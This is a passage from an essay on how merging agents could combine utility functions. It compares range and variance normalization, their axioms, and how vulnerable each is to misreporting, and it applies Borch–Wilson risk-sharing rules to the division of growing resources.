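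### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required society's choice between two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens objected that this leaves no way to judge whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, because that judgment requires comparing x and y with other options. They dropped the part of Arrow's condition that makes social preferences ignore changes in how strongly people prefer one option to another, and showed that relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies the conditions.

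A simpler derivation appears in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo 2017). Suppose a planner makes one party slightly more likely to get its best outcome rather than its worst. How much of the same kind of probability would the planner take from another party in return? Under relative utilitarianism the exchange rate is always one to one. Börgers and Choo obtain this result from three conditions:

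- The exchange rate between two parties depends only on those two parties' preferences.
- It stays the same when the parties change their minds about a redundant option, meaning one that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the others, both before and after the change.
- Swapping the parties' identities makes no difference.

Their proof needs at least three parties and more than six times as many options as parties, so it doesn't cover a merger of two.

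Karni and Weymark (2024) cover that case in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They add one condition to Harsanyi's: if two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and nobody else cares, the planner is indifferent. The strength of a preference is the difference in the party's utility between the two lotteries on the zero-one scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using this scale to compare parties is a normative judgment. A party that rejects that judgment therefore has no reason to accept the theorem's equal weights.

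Anyone who uses the rule must also decide which outcomes count towards the range. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give separate axioms for a range over currently feasible options and for a range over all possible options. When technology makes a known possibility achievable, weights can change under the first range but not under the second. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first for bargaining.

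Under their axioms, adding a new option has no effect on how the successor ranks the old ones if every party considers it exactly as good as some lottery over them. Such an option leaves each party's range over feasible outcomes unchanged. Only an option that is better than a party's previous best, or worse than its previous worst, can change the weights. Growth from 2 to 200 units extends the range for both L and B, but far more for L.

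A party can lose from new technology even when the weights stay fixed. In the earlier example where technology makes utilities of (1, 0.7) possible, both parties' ranges are 1 before and after. The highest sum was 1.5, at (0.75, 0.75), and the new option raises it to 1.7. The second party loses 0.05, just as it did under the Nash solution. Peitler and Schlag show the same effect in a wage negotiation, where better options for a worker can leave the worker with less.

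### What happens when the universe turns out to be larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise a different objection in the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They consider a person who gives some credence to moral views on which value is bounded and some to views on which it is unbounded. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view that is linear in resources, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better, while on a bounded view it may hardly improve. Someone who normalizes by range would therefore cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, even in a decision whose effects were already known. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd and find variance normalization more plausible.

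In the running example, resources also grow a billionfold, from 200 to 200 billion units, and L's weight relative to B's falls by the same factor. But B receives only 20.7 of the new units, and L receives the rest. L still gets almost all the resources because the number of units to divide has risen as much as L's weight per unit has fallen.

L does lose its influence in choices whose stakes have not grown. Suppose the successor must also decide how to use a unique site that no other resources can replace. One use would add 10 to L's utility, and the other would add 0.01 to B's. At R = 200, L's gain is nearly 5% of its range and B's is about 1%, so the successor chooses L's use. At R = 200 billion, L's gain is one part in 20 billion of its range, while B's is still about 1%. The successor now chooses B's use, and would do so even if it added only a millionth of a unit to B's utility.

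Whether this is absurd depends on what L receives in return. L would gladly have agreed to lose the site in exchange for growth that brought it nearly 200 billion units, but if L only learns that distant galaxies exist, it loses the site and gains nothing.

The objection is therefore much stronger when the range covers every future humanity might reach than when it covers only what the successor could bring about. The discovery of a larger universe in the 1920s did little to change what any one person could achieve. Such a discovery would matter more for a successor that can eventually reach the galaxies, but L still bears a risk, because it gives up influence over early decisions and the expansion that would compensate it may fail.

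According to a reply in the comments on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong measures the range over the expected utilities of policies, not over the best and worst possible outcomes. This makes the problem somewhat smaller. If the successor's best policy for L has a 1% chance of reaching 200 billion units and otherwise leaves it with 200, L's range is about 2 billion. That is a hundred times smaller than the range based on the best possible outcome, but still 10 million times larger than before the possibility arose.

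### Parties that sort options into two classes

The rule can also give an unlikely moral theory control over ordinary decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian theory limits value to the range between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying.

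Suppose the lie would save four people, each counted as one happy life. If a happy life and a life of agony are equally far from zero, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, and saving four of them is worth 4/20,000,000,000 = 0.0000000002 on the zero-one scale. Under the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and not lying is the whole range, or 1. Multiplying by Sophie's credences gives 0.01 against lying and about 0.0000000002 in favour, so she must tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that the verdict would be the same even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

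The absolutist theory has this advantage because it classes nearly all options as either permissible or forbidden, and many everyday choices include options of both kinds. The utilitarian theory's range depends on extreme outcomes that Sophie will almost certainly never face.

Two-class preferences would also be a serious problem in a merger. Suppose B were replaced by a party that gets utility 1 if it receives at least 199 units and 0 otherwise. At R = 200, the range-weighted successor would give this party 199 units and leave L with 1, because L would lose only 199/200 of its range while the other party would gain all of its range. The Nash solution with disagreement at (0, 0) would instead use a lottery that gives the threshold party its 199 units with a probability of about 50%, leaving L with an expected 100 units. If resources then grew to 20,000 units and the threshold stayed the same,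 range normalization would still give the threshold party its 199 units, but L would lose only about 1% of the total.

### Armstrong's comparison of formal properties

Armstrong came to think more highly of range normalization after working on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where he calls it min-max, he describes it as the "dumbest" method but finds that it has the best formal properties. He compares it with methods including mean-max normalization, which sets the distance between a party's average and best options to 1, and mean-difference normalization, which sets the average gap between two randomly chosen options to 1.

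| | Range | Mean-max | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale for a utility function and its opposite | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant observations make no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing other options never changes a choice | No | No | No | No |
| No party can ever gain by misreporting its utility | No | No | No | No |

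A duplicate is a second option that every party values exactly as much as the first. Adding one can't change anyone's maximum or minimum, but it can change an average. Suppose there are two parties and two options, and each party assigns a utility of 1 to a different option and 0 to the other. Mean-max normalization gives both parties the same weight. Adding a duplicate of the first party's favourite and counting all three options equally raises the average to 2/3 for the first party and lowers it to 1/3 for the second. The distances from average to best are now 1/3 and 2/3, so the first party has twice the weight of the second, which changes the compromise.

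Irrelevant observations matter because a policy specifies what the agent will do after each thing it might see. Suppose a party's utility depends on a single choice and is 0 or 1. With two policies counted equally, the variance is 1/4. Now suppose the agent first sees whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, with equal probability. There are now four policies, because the agent's choice can depend on the colour. Their expected utilities are 0, ½, ½ and 1, so the variance falls to 1/8. Under variance normalization, the party's weight rises by about 41% compared with a party that cares only about other choices. The range is still 1. Variance and mean difference both fail this test, which Armstrong considers "a big worry" because an agent could never safely ignore irrelevant details.

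But range normalization depends on the worst outcome, and Armstrong sees no clear reason why that outcome should matter. He suspects that counting it leaves a party open to extortion. If L could develop a technology that would reduce B's utility to −1, B's range at R = 200 would double and its weight would halve. B would receive 4.61 units instead of 5.30, even though the successor would never use the technology. Each party would therefore have a reason to make worse outcomes possible for the other.

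An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much the worst outcome can matter. Three moral views have equal credence, and all of them assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future. The first view is unbounded and assigns only 0.0001 to a happy civilization confined to the solar system. The second and third have a ceiling and assign it 0.8. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views but −10,000 on the third, which has no floor.

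A cautious option offers a 90% chance of the happy civilization, with 5% each for the best future and extinction. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of the best future, 20% for extinction and 10% for a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future and the views share a scale from extinction to the best future, the average values are 0.53 for the cautious option and −333 for the ambitious one. If the scale runs from the worst future to the best, the averages become 0.14 and 0.17, so the ambitious option ranks higher. On the first scale, the view without a floor determines the result because it favours the cautious option by about 1,000, while the other two views have preferences smaller than 1. On the second scale, it favours the cautious option by only 0.10. The other view with a ceiling favours the same option by less than 0.09, and the unbounded view's preference of nearly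 0.28 for the ambitious option outweighs the two combined.

Armstrong preferred mean-max normalization. The mean is the utility a party could expect from a randomly chosen policy, and the maximum is the utility it could expect from the best one. In his view, the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move from the mean to the maximum.

In the running example, mean-max normalization strongly favours B. If every division of the resources counts equally, the average division leaves L halfway to its maximum at any level of R. At R = 200 it leaves B only 0.005 below its maximum, because almost any random division satisfies B. The weight ratio is therefore 100/0.005 = 20,000, compared with 200 under range normalization, and it grows with the square of R. B receives 9.9 units, which is still only 5% of the total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject mean-max normalization because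 of this kind of bias. The method gives more weight to a theory on which most options are close to the best than to the exact opposite of that theory.

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that far-fetched possibilities should not determine present decisions, and proposed giving an extra dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter then noticed that if a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it makes an extra dollar more valuable under that theory, which lowers the theory's weight and leads the agent to spend even less on it. With logarithmic utility, the agent ends up spending nothing on it. Another comment pointed out that an agent often can't search all its possible policies for the best and the worst, but can estimate a variance from a random sample.

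### Utilities without a feasible maximum

Range normalization requires a finite range. Karni and Weymark assume a finite set of outcomes, so every party has a best and a worst outcome. B's utility never reaches its ceiling, but the rule can still use the ceiling as the maximum. L's utility has no ceiling, so if there is no limit to the resources that the successor might eventually control, L's range is infinite and its weight is zero.

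With no limit on future resources, the successor maximizes B's utility alone. B always benefits at least slightly from another unit, so a successor that holds 200 units today gives all of them to B. But if future resources have a finite limit, L's share of those resources approaches 100% as the limit rises.

The parties could agree on a limit, but the number they choose would then determine the weights. They could also use expected utility, as Armstrong does. Suppose resources start at 200 units and repeatedly double with probability q, until a doubling fails and growth stops for good. The most that L can expect is then

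200 × (1 − q) / (1 − 2q),

provided q is below ½. This is 600 units at q = 0.4 and 5,100 at q = 0.49. At q = 0.5 or above it is infinite, and L's weight is zero again. A small disagreement about the chances of future growth can therefore change L's weight by a large factor, or eliminate it.

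## Variance normalization and the choice of measure

Variance normalization rescales the parties' utilities to have equal variance over the options, and the successor maximizes the sum of the rescaled utilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Doubling a party's utilities doubles their standard deviation, so in the original units a party's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. The weight ratio, B's weight divided by L's, is therefore L's standard deviation divided by B's.

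Variance depends on the utilities of all the options, whereas range depends only on the highest and lowest. Suppose one party assigns utilities of 0, 0, 6 and 6 to four options, and another assigns 0, 3, 3 and 6. Both have a range of 6. If the options count equally, the standard deviations are 3 and 2.12, so variance normalization gives the second party 41% more weight. The weights depend on how much each option counts, so the method needs a measure over options, which assigns each one a probability or frequency.

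### The principle of equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for variance normalization from a principle of equal say, which holds that moral theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. Simpler ways of choosing a scale can violate this principle badly. For example, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If a person sets the scale by assuming that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will settle almost every real choice, because its stakes grow with population and those of average utilitarianism do not. If she assumes instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism will settle almost every choice.

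L and B face the same difficulty. If they agree to count each agent's gain from 0 to 2 units of resources equally, the weight ratio is 2.31 and B receives 0.84 units however large R becomes. If they instead count each agent's gain from 0 to 200 billion units equally, the ratio is 200 billion and B receives 26 of the first 200 units.

A theory with almost no credence can also determine what a person should do. Suppose she gives one chance in a million to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives, and gives the rest of her credence to utilitarianism. If both views value a life equally, she must refuse to lie even to save billions, because a millionth of 10^100 is still 10^94.

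One objection to variance normalization is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to a theory, a decision-maker should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They defend it as a way to limit fanatical theories, or to set a common scale where no true one exists. The objection has less force in a merger because the parties are agents with interests of their own. But equal say ignores what each party contributes. Parties of unequal strength could multiply their variance weights by agreed shares of power, just as a person multiplies each theory's scaled values by their credence in that theory.

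Variance normalization can help with Sophie's choice about lying to a murderer, where range normalization let 1% credence in an absolutist theory outweigh four lives. Suppose the theory forbids half of the options in the measure. Its standard deviation is then half its range, so lying is 2 standard deviations worse than telling the truth, or 0.02 after multiplying by her credence. Saving four lives is worth 4 divided by the utilitarian theory's standard deviation in lives, so Sophie should lie only if that standard deviation is below about 200 lives. With a credence of 0.000001% in the absolutist theory, the threshold rises to about 200 million lives. Whether variance normalization gives the intended answer depends on how much weight the measure gives to options that affect enormous numbers of people.

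### Two derivations of the rule

A theory on which all options are equally good would have no influence on any choice. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore measure a theory's influence by the distance from its utility function to the nearest uniform function, one that gives every option the same number. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form a diagonal line.

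For example, the nearest uniform function to utilities of −4 and 1 gives both options −1.5. The distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.54. For utilities of 3 and 4 the distance is 0.71, so equal say requires multiplying the second pair by five relative to the first. In general, the distance is the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options. Since n is the same for every theory, equal distance means equal variance.

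This derivation uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Summing the differences along all the coordinates instead gives a method that equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, and using only the largest difference gives range normalization. In the earlier example with four options, the party with utilities 0, 3, 3 and 6 has 1.41 times the other's weight under Euclidean distance, twice the other's weight under summed differences, and the same weight under the largest difference. Euclidean distance is the only measure in this family that treats all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that some people might prefer another as a matter of mathematical taste.

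Their other derivation uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose a theory gains a tiny amount of credence, and nobody knows how the remaining credence is divided. The gain changes the choice between options A and B only if they were almost tied. A theory that puts A ahead by 2 can overturn twice as large a lead as one that puts A ahead by 1 can, so it is twice as likely to be decisive. Theories therefore have equal chances of being decisive only if they have the same mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two options.

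But a larger gap also makes a changed choice worth more to a theory. Doubling the gap makes the extra credence twice as likely to change the choice and makes the change worth twice as much, so the expected benefit is four times as large. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the squared gap, which averages twice the variance for two independently drawn options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that variance normalization is the only method that equalizes this expected benefit across theories when the same scale is also used to make the decisions. They prefer variance because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument, whereas range follows only from a version of the distance argument and mean absolute difference only from a version of the voting argument.

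The voting argument assumes that agents know very little about which options they will face. Relabelling the options must leave the probabilities unchanged, and the presence of one option must carry no information about which others are available. Two parties negotiating a merger usually know each other's goals and can predict many of their disagreements, so the argument fits better when agents adopt a rule before they know whom they will merge with.

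Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can also prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory in which the person has any credence. The danger arises when the weights change between choices. A successor with constant positive weights can avoid it by planning the whole series, since a series that is worse for every party also has a lower weighted sum.

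### How the measure determines the weights

Suppose every split of R between L and B is equally likely. L's standard deviation is R/√12, and B's variance is

(1 − e^(−2R))/(2R) − ((1 − e^(−R))/R)².

At R = 2 the standard deviations are 0.577 for L and 0.242 for B. At R = 200 they are 57.7 and 0.0497. The table compares the resulting weight ratios with those of the other methods under the same measure.

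| | Weight ratio, R = 2 | Weight ratio, R = 200 | B's resources, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.31 | 200 | 5.3 |
| Variance | 2.39 | 1,160 | 7.1 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.46 | 6,730 | 8.8 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2.50 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

At R = 200, variance normalization gives B almost six times the weight it has under range normalization. The gap widens with further growth because B's standard deviation shrinks while L's keeps rising. For large R, the ratio is approximately R^1.5/√6.

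A measure based on the numbers in the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* gives the opposite result. Suppose half the options are worth nothing to either party and one in 10,000 is the best possible for both. The rest resemble the happy civilization confined to the solar system, which gives B 0.8 of its maximum utility and L 0.0001 of its own. If both utility functions are scaled from 0 to 1, range normalization gives the parties equal weights. On that scale, L's standard deviation is about 0.01 and B's is about 0.40, so variance normalization gives L about 40 times B's weight.

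The reversal comes from how each party's utilities cluster. When every split of 200 units is equally likely, 98.5% of the splits give B at least 3 units and therefore at least 95% of its maximum. B regards nearly all the options as equally good, so its standard deviation is 5% of its range. L's utilities are spread evenly, and its standard deviation is 29% of its range. Under the other measure, L regards nearly all options as alike, with one rare exception, while B's options fall into two large groups. Compared with range normalization, variance normalization favours whichever party sees little difference among most of the options, whether the rare exceptions are very good or very bad.

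The same reversal can occur without any change in the utility functions. Suppose that at R = 200 half the options waste all the resources, and the other half are equally likely splits. The weight ratio falls from 1,160 to 129, which is less than under range normalization, and B receives 4.9 units instead of 7.1. If about 11% of the options waste everything, variance and range normalization give the same ratio. The successor would never choose to waste everything, yet the number of wasteful options in the measure affects how it divides the resources. L therefore has a reason to argue for including them, and B for leaving them out.

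Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign to options before seeing any evidence. They acknowledge that different people may have different priors, but reply that combining preferences requires a common set of beliefs anyway. This leaves open whose prior two merging parties should use. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested picking a party at random and then taking its favourite policy. For L and B, this puts half the probability on giving L everything and half on giving B everything. Each party's standard deviation is then exactly half its range, so variance normalization yields the same weights as range normalization.

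### Larger worlds and two ways to bet on the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer variance to range partly because they think learning that the universe is larger should not make an unbounded view irrelevant. But variance normalization solves this problem only under some measures. If every split remains equally likely as R grows from 200 to 200 billion, the weight ratio grows by a factor of about 30 trillion, compared with a billion under range normalization. Moorhouse and MacAskill's version avoids this because its prior distribution over outcomes is fixed, so cosmological discoveries don't change the weights.

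Each party's influence can still change enormously. According to a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date*, someone who normalizes while uncertain about the size of the universe will put almost all effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

The prior may also include worlds far larger than the actual one. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the objection that proponents of unbounded views, if they didn't know what the world is like, would most want influence in worlds where they could create more value than is possible here. On that approach, they should have very little influence in this world. In the running example, giving a one-in-a-million probability to R = 200 billion raises L's standard deviation from 57.7 to about 115 million. If R then turns out to be 200, the weight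 ratio is about 2.3 billion and B receives 21.6 units, three times as much as it would without that possibility.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tested several normalizations on the earlier choice between a cautious ("safety-focused") option and an ambitious ("upside-focused") one. As before, the cautious option is far better if the three moral views agree on the difference between extinction and the best future. Under variance normalization, it is only slightly better. A third method, which compares the views in pairs, strongly favours the ambitious option.

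The pairwise method looks for something on which two views already agree. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both count bad things linearly, so Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst future the same value on both. The two views with a ceiling agree about every choice among futures better than extinction, so the best future has the same value on those two. Together these comparisons put all three views on one scale:

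| | Unbounded | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Happy civilization in the solar system | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |

If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the average value is about 167 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the ambitious one. The unbounded view has by far the most at stake in the best future, so it determines the result. But the method requires the parties to share some judgment to start from, and a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer may share none.

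The near-tie under variance normalization depends on the prior. Suppose half the outcomes in the prior are extinction, one in 10,000 is the best future, one in 10,000 is the worst, and the rest are the happy civilization. With each view divided by its standard deviation, the cautious option averages 1.8 and the ambitious one 11.3. If the best future instead makes up one outcome in 100, and the happy civilization correspondingly fewer, the averages become 0.8 and −0.8. This change raises the unbounded view's standard deviation about sevenfold and reduces its weight by the same factor. It has almost no effect on the weight of the view without a floor, because that view's standard deviation comes almost entirely from the worst future.

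Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the difference between extinction and the best future should count for more on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, because it does under both the variance and pairwise methods. The example with equally likely splits shows that this result doesn't hold for every measure.

### Minor variants and irrelevant observations

Variance is sensitive to duplicate options, which matters when technology produces many versions of the same thing. Suppose the parties have equal weights and the successor has 100 options. One option has a utility of 1 for L and 0 for B, another has a utility of 1 for B and 0 for L, and the remaining 98 have a utility of 0 for both.

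A new manufacturing process then turns L's favourite option into 100 versions that both parties consider equivalent. If all 199 options now count equally, about half of them satisfy L completely. L's standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.50, while B's falls from 0.10 to 0.07. B now has seven times L's weight, although neither party can get anything it couldn't get before. L would have a reason to oppose the process even though it produces more of what L likes. Under range normalization the weights would stay equal.

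A measure can keep duplicate options from shifting the weights by dividing the original option's probability among its versions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a companion to Armstrong's main post, therefore treats sensitivity to duplicates as less of a concern once a measure exists. But somebody has to decide which options count as versions of the same thing, which is difficult if one party slightly prefers some of them. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* described how someone could also rig the weights by including impossible outcomes that one theory considers extremely good or bad and another considers almost neutral. This raises the first theory's variance, which lowers its weight.

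Irrelevant observations, such as the colour of a star, lower the variance because the good and bad choices within a random policy partly cancel. With k equally likely observations, the variance from the choice falls to 1/k of its former value. If the observation precedes every choice, all parties' variances fall by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same.

The weights do change if the observation precedes only some choices, even if it reveals nothing that either party cares about. Suppose a new sensor produces 100 equally likely readings, none of them useful, before decisions that matter only to L. L's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its previous value, so its weight rises tenfold relative to a party concerned only with other decisions. The companion posts distinguish these cases as "weak" and "strong" irrelevance, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists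 variance as satisfying only the weak condition. Mean absolute difference satisfies neither, because how much it shrinks depends on the shape of each party's utilities.

### Misreporting preferences

Under range normalization, a party can often gain by exaggerating. It reports 1 for every option it likes better than some threshold and 0 for the rest, which gives it the greatest possible influence over whether the successor chooses an option above that threshold. If the other party can inspect its utility function and detect a lie, the exaggerating party might instead change its preferences before the merger so that they really are this extreme.

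Exaggeration usually raises the variance of a party's reported utilities, so variance normalization gives each reported difference less weight. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Cotton-Barratt showed that the method resists misreporting in certain circumstances, when a party doesn't know what the other utilities will be. The voting argument suggests why. Suppose a party's true utility is u and it reports v. The probability that its report changes the choice between two options is proportional to their difference in v, and when the choice changes, the party gains their difference in u. Averaged over all pairs of options, the product of these differences is proportional to the covariance of u and v. Variance normalization divides v by its standard deviation, so the expected gain is proportional to the correlation between u and v, which an honest report maximizes at 1.

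The protection can disappear when a party knows the other's utility function. In the running example at R = 2, B knows that L's utility is linear. B can report its true utility or claim that any amount below some threshold is worthless. The table shows what B receives under a measure that makes every split equally likely.

| B's report | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
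| Its true utility | 0.84 units | 0.87 units |
| 1 for at least 1.5 units, otherwise 0 | 1.5 units | 0 units |
| 1 for at least 1.99 units, otherwise 0 | 1.99 units | 1.99 units |

Both false claims succeed under range normalization. Under variance normalization, L receives everything if B claims to need 1.5 units, because satisfying that claim would add 2.31 to B's rescaled utility but subtract 2.60 from L's. The more extreme claim still succeeds because only one split in 200 would satisfy it. B's reported standard deviation is therefore only 0.07, and satisfying the claim adds about 14 to B's rescaled utility while subtracting 3.4 from L's. B's true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.86, and L keeps 0.01 units.

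The resistance to misreporting also requires the parties to share beliefs about which outcomes are likely. According to the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, the voting theorist Jameson Quinn strongly warned that this assumption is far from true in practice. Quinn considered the strategic behaviour encouraged by quadratic voting, a related system in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, to be particularly bad. If a party believes that only two options have a real chance, it can report a large difference between them and rate everything else in the middle. The reported variance stays low because most options in the measure have the same rating, so the party gains influence over the one choice it expects to matter.

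Demski did not follow all of Quinn's reasoning but came to think that range normalization was probably better in practice. When everyone exaggerates under range normalization, the result is approval voting, in which each participant accepts or rejects each option, and Demski considers that a fairly good system. He also noted that a voting method should ultimately be judged by the quality of its outcomes rather than by its resistance to strategic reports.

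## Who gains from new resources and technology when the weights are fixed

Whatever method the parties use to set the weights, they may apply it only once, when they merge, and build the resulting weights into the successor. The weights then stay fixed as resources grow. How the successor divides the added resources depends on how quickly each party's returns diminish. Economists worked out this relationship in the 1960s while studying how groups share risks.

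### The Borch–Wilson rule

*Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) studies companies that insure other insurers. If each company trades at the market price, the resulting division of risks is not in general Pareto optimal, so the companies have to negotiate. *The theory of syndicates* (Wilson, 1968) analyses groups whose members make joint decisions under uncertainty and share the payoff. A merged agent is much like such a syndicate.

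At the successor's best division, moving a little resource from one party to the other cannot raise the weighted sum. If the parties receive x_1 and x_2, it follows that

w_1 × u_1′(x_1) = w_2 × u_2′(x_2),

where u′ is marginal utility, the utility gained per unit from a very small addition. Now let resources grow slightly, and let party i receive d_i of the new amount. Its marginal utility falls by approximately the fraction d_i/T_i, where T_i is its risk tolerance, −u_i′/u_i″. The two sides stay equal only if both fall by the same fraction, so d_1/T_1 = d_2/T_2. Each party's share of an additional unit is therefore

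T_i / (T_1 + T_2).

With more than two parties, the denominator is the sum of all their risk tolerances.

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, interprets risk tolerance as roughly the amount r at which someone is indifferent between doing nothing and taking a gamble with equal chances of winning r and losing r/2. The marginal utility of a party with a high risk tolerance changes slowly, so that party must receive more of the new resources before its marginal utility falls as far as everyone else's.

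The weights determine how much each party has to begin with. They don't appear in the formula, so they affect the division of growth only if risk tolerance depends on the starting amount. For example, suppose B merges with another bounded party, whose utility is 1 − e^(−z/3) when it receives z. B's risk tolerance is 1 and the other party's is 3 at every level of resources. As long as both parties receive something, B gets 25% of each new unit and the other party gets 75%, whatever the weights.

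The rule also applies to losses. Each party's allotment depends only on the total, so when the total is uncertain, no party with a finite, positive risk tolerance gains while another loses.

### A fixed ratio in the running example

L receives all of each additional unit because its risk tolerance is infinite. If the parties keep the weight ratio of 2.31 that range normalization sets at R = 2, B's allotment stays at ln 2.31, or about 0.84 units.

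| | R = 2 | R = 200 | R = 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's resources | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B's share of resources | 42% | 0.42% | about 4 parts in a trillion |
| Fraction of maximum utility, L | 58% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| Fraction of maximum utility, B | 66% | 57% | 57% |

B's utility is 0.57 in all three columns. It falls as a fraction of the maximum because the most B could obtain rises from 0.865 to almost 1.

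Another 3.8 units would bring B to 99% of its maximum. At R = 200 that is less than 2% of the new resources, but the successor won't transfer them because L would lose 3.8 units of utility while B would gain only 0.42, or 0.98 after multiplying by the weight ratio. No single ratio suits both amounts of resources. A ratio of 100 would bring B to 99% at R = 200, but at R = 2 it would give B everything, since B needs 4.6 units to reach that level.

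B is like a creditor with a fixed claim, and L is like a shareholder. If resources fell from 2 units to 1, L would bear the whole loss, dropping from 1.16 units to 0.16. B would lose something only if the total fell below 0.84 units, and by then L would have nothing. If a gamble can't take the total below that level, the successor treats it as L would, as with the earlier coin flip. B has no stake in such gambles or in further growth.

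Fixed weights therefore differ greatly from fixed shares. If L and B each owned half of everything, B would hold 100 units at R = 200, but the two would disagree about risk. As equal shareholders in a company, L would want it to have infinite risk tolerance, while B, which bears only half of each gain or loss, would want it to have a risk tolerance of 2. Smith analyses this problem and shows that if a company respects its shareholders' unanimous preferences, its risk tolerance must lie between the lowest and the highest that any of them would choose.

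### Power utilities

L and B are extreme cases. Power utilities cover many of the cases in between. They have the form

u(x) = x^(1−c) / (1−c),

where c is a positive number other than 1 that measures curvature. Risk tolerance is x/c, so it rises in proportion to what the party has, and rises faster if the curvature is low. With curvature below 1, utility grows without limit. With curvature above 1, it is negative and approaches a ceiling of 0.

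Suppose one party has curvature 0.5, the other has curvature 2, and the weights are equal. The best division then gives x to the first party and y to the second, where x = y⁴.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 2 | R = 200 | R = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, curvature 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 196.3 | 19,988 |
| Resources, curvature 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| Share of total, curvature 2 | 91% | 50% | 1.9% | 0.06% |
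| Share of next unit, curvature 2 | 72% | 20% | 0.47% | 0.015% |

The more curved party's share shrinks because the two curvatures differ, not because its utility is bounded. If the curvatures are 0.25 and 0.5, both utilities are unbounded and the condition becomes x = y². The party with curvature 0.5 receives 1 unit at R = 2, 13.7 at R = 200 and 141 at R = 20,000. Its resources and utility rise without limit, but its share of the total falls from 50% to 6.8% and then to 0.7%. If both parties have curvature 2, both utilities are bounded, but the shares stay constant as R grows.

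In *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, Hara and Kuzmics (2004) prove a general version of this result for parties with the same beliefs and diminishing returns. As the total grows without limit, the parties whose risk tolerance eventually rises fastest get a share approaching 100% of both the total and each additional unit. With power utilities, these are the parties with the lowest curvature. As the total shrinks towards zero, the parties with the highest curvature get nearly everything. Both results hold at any positive weights, which affect only how quickly the shares approach these limits.

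As resources grow, a party with intermediate curvature gets a larger share of each additional unit at first and then a smaller one. If a third party with curvature 1 and the same weight joins the example with curvatures of 0.5 and 2, its share of the next unit is 17% when the three parties hold 0.11 units in total, 40% at 0.81 units, 29% at 3 units and 5% at 113 units.

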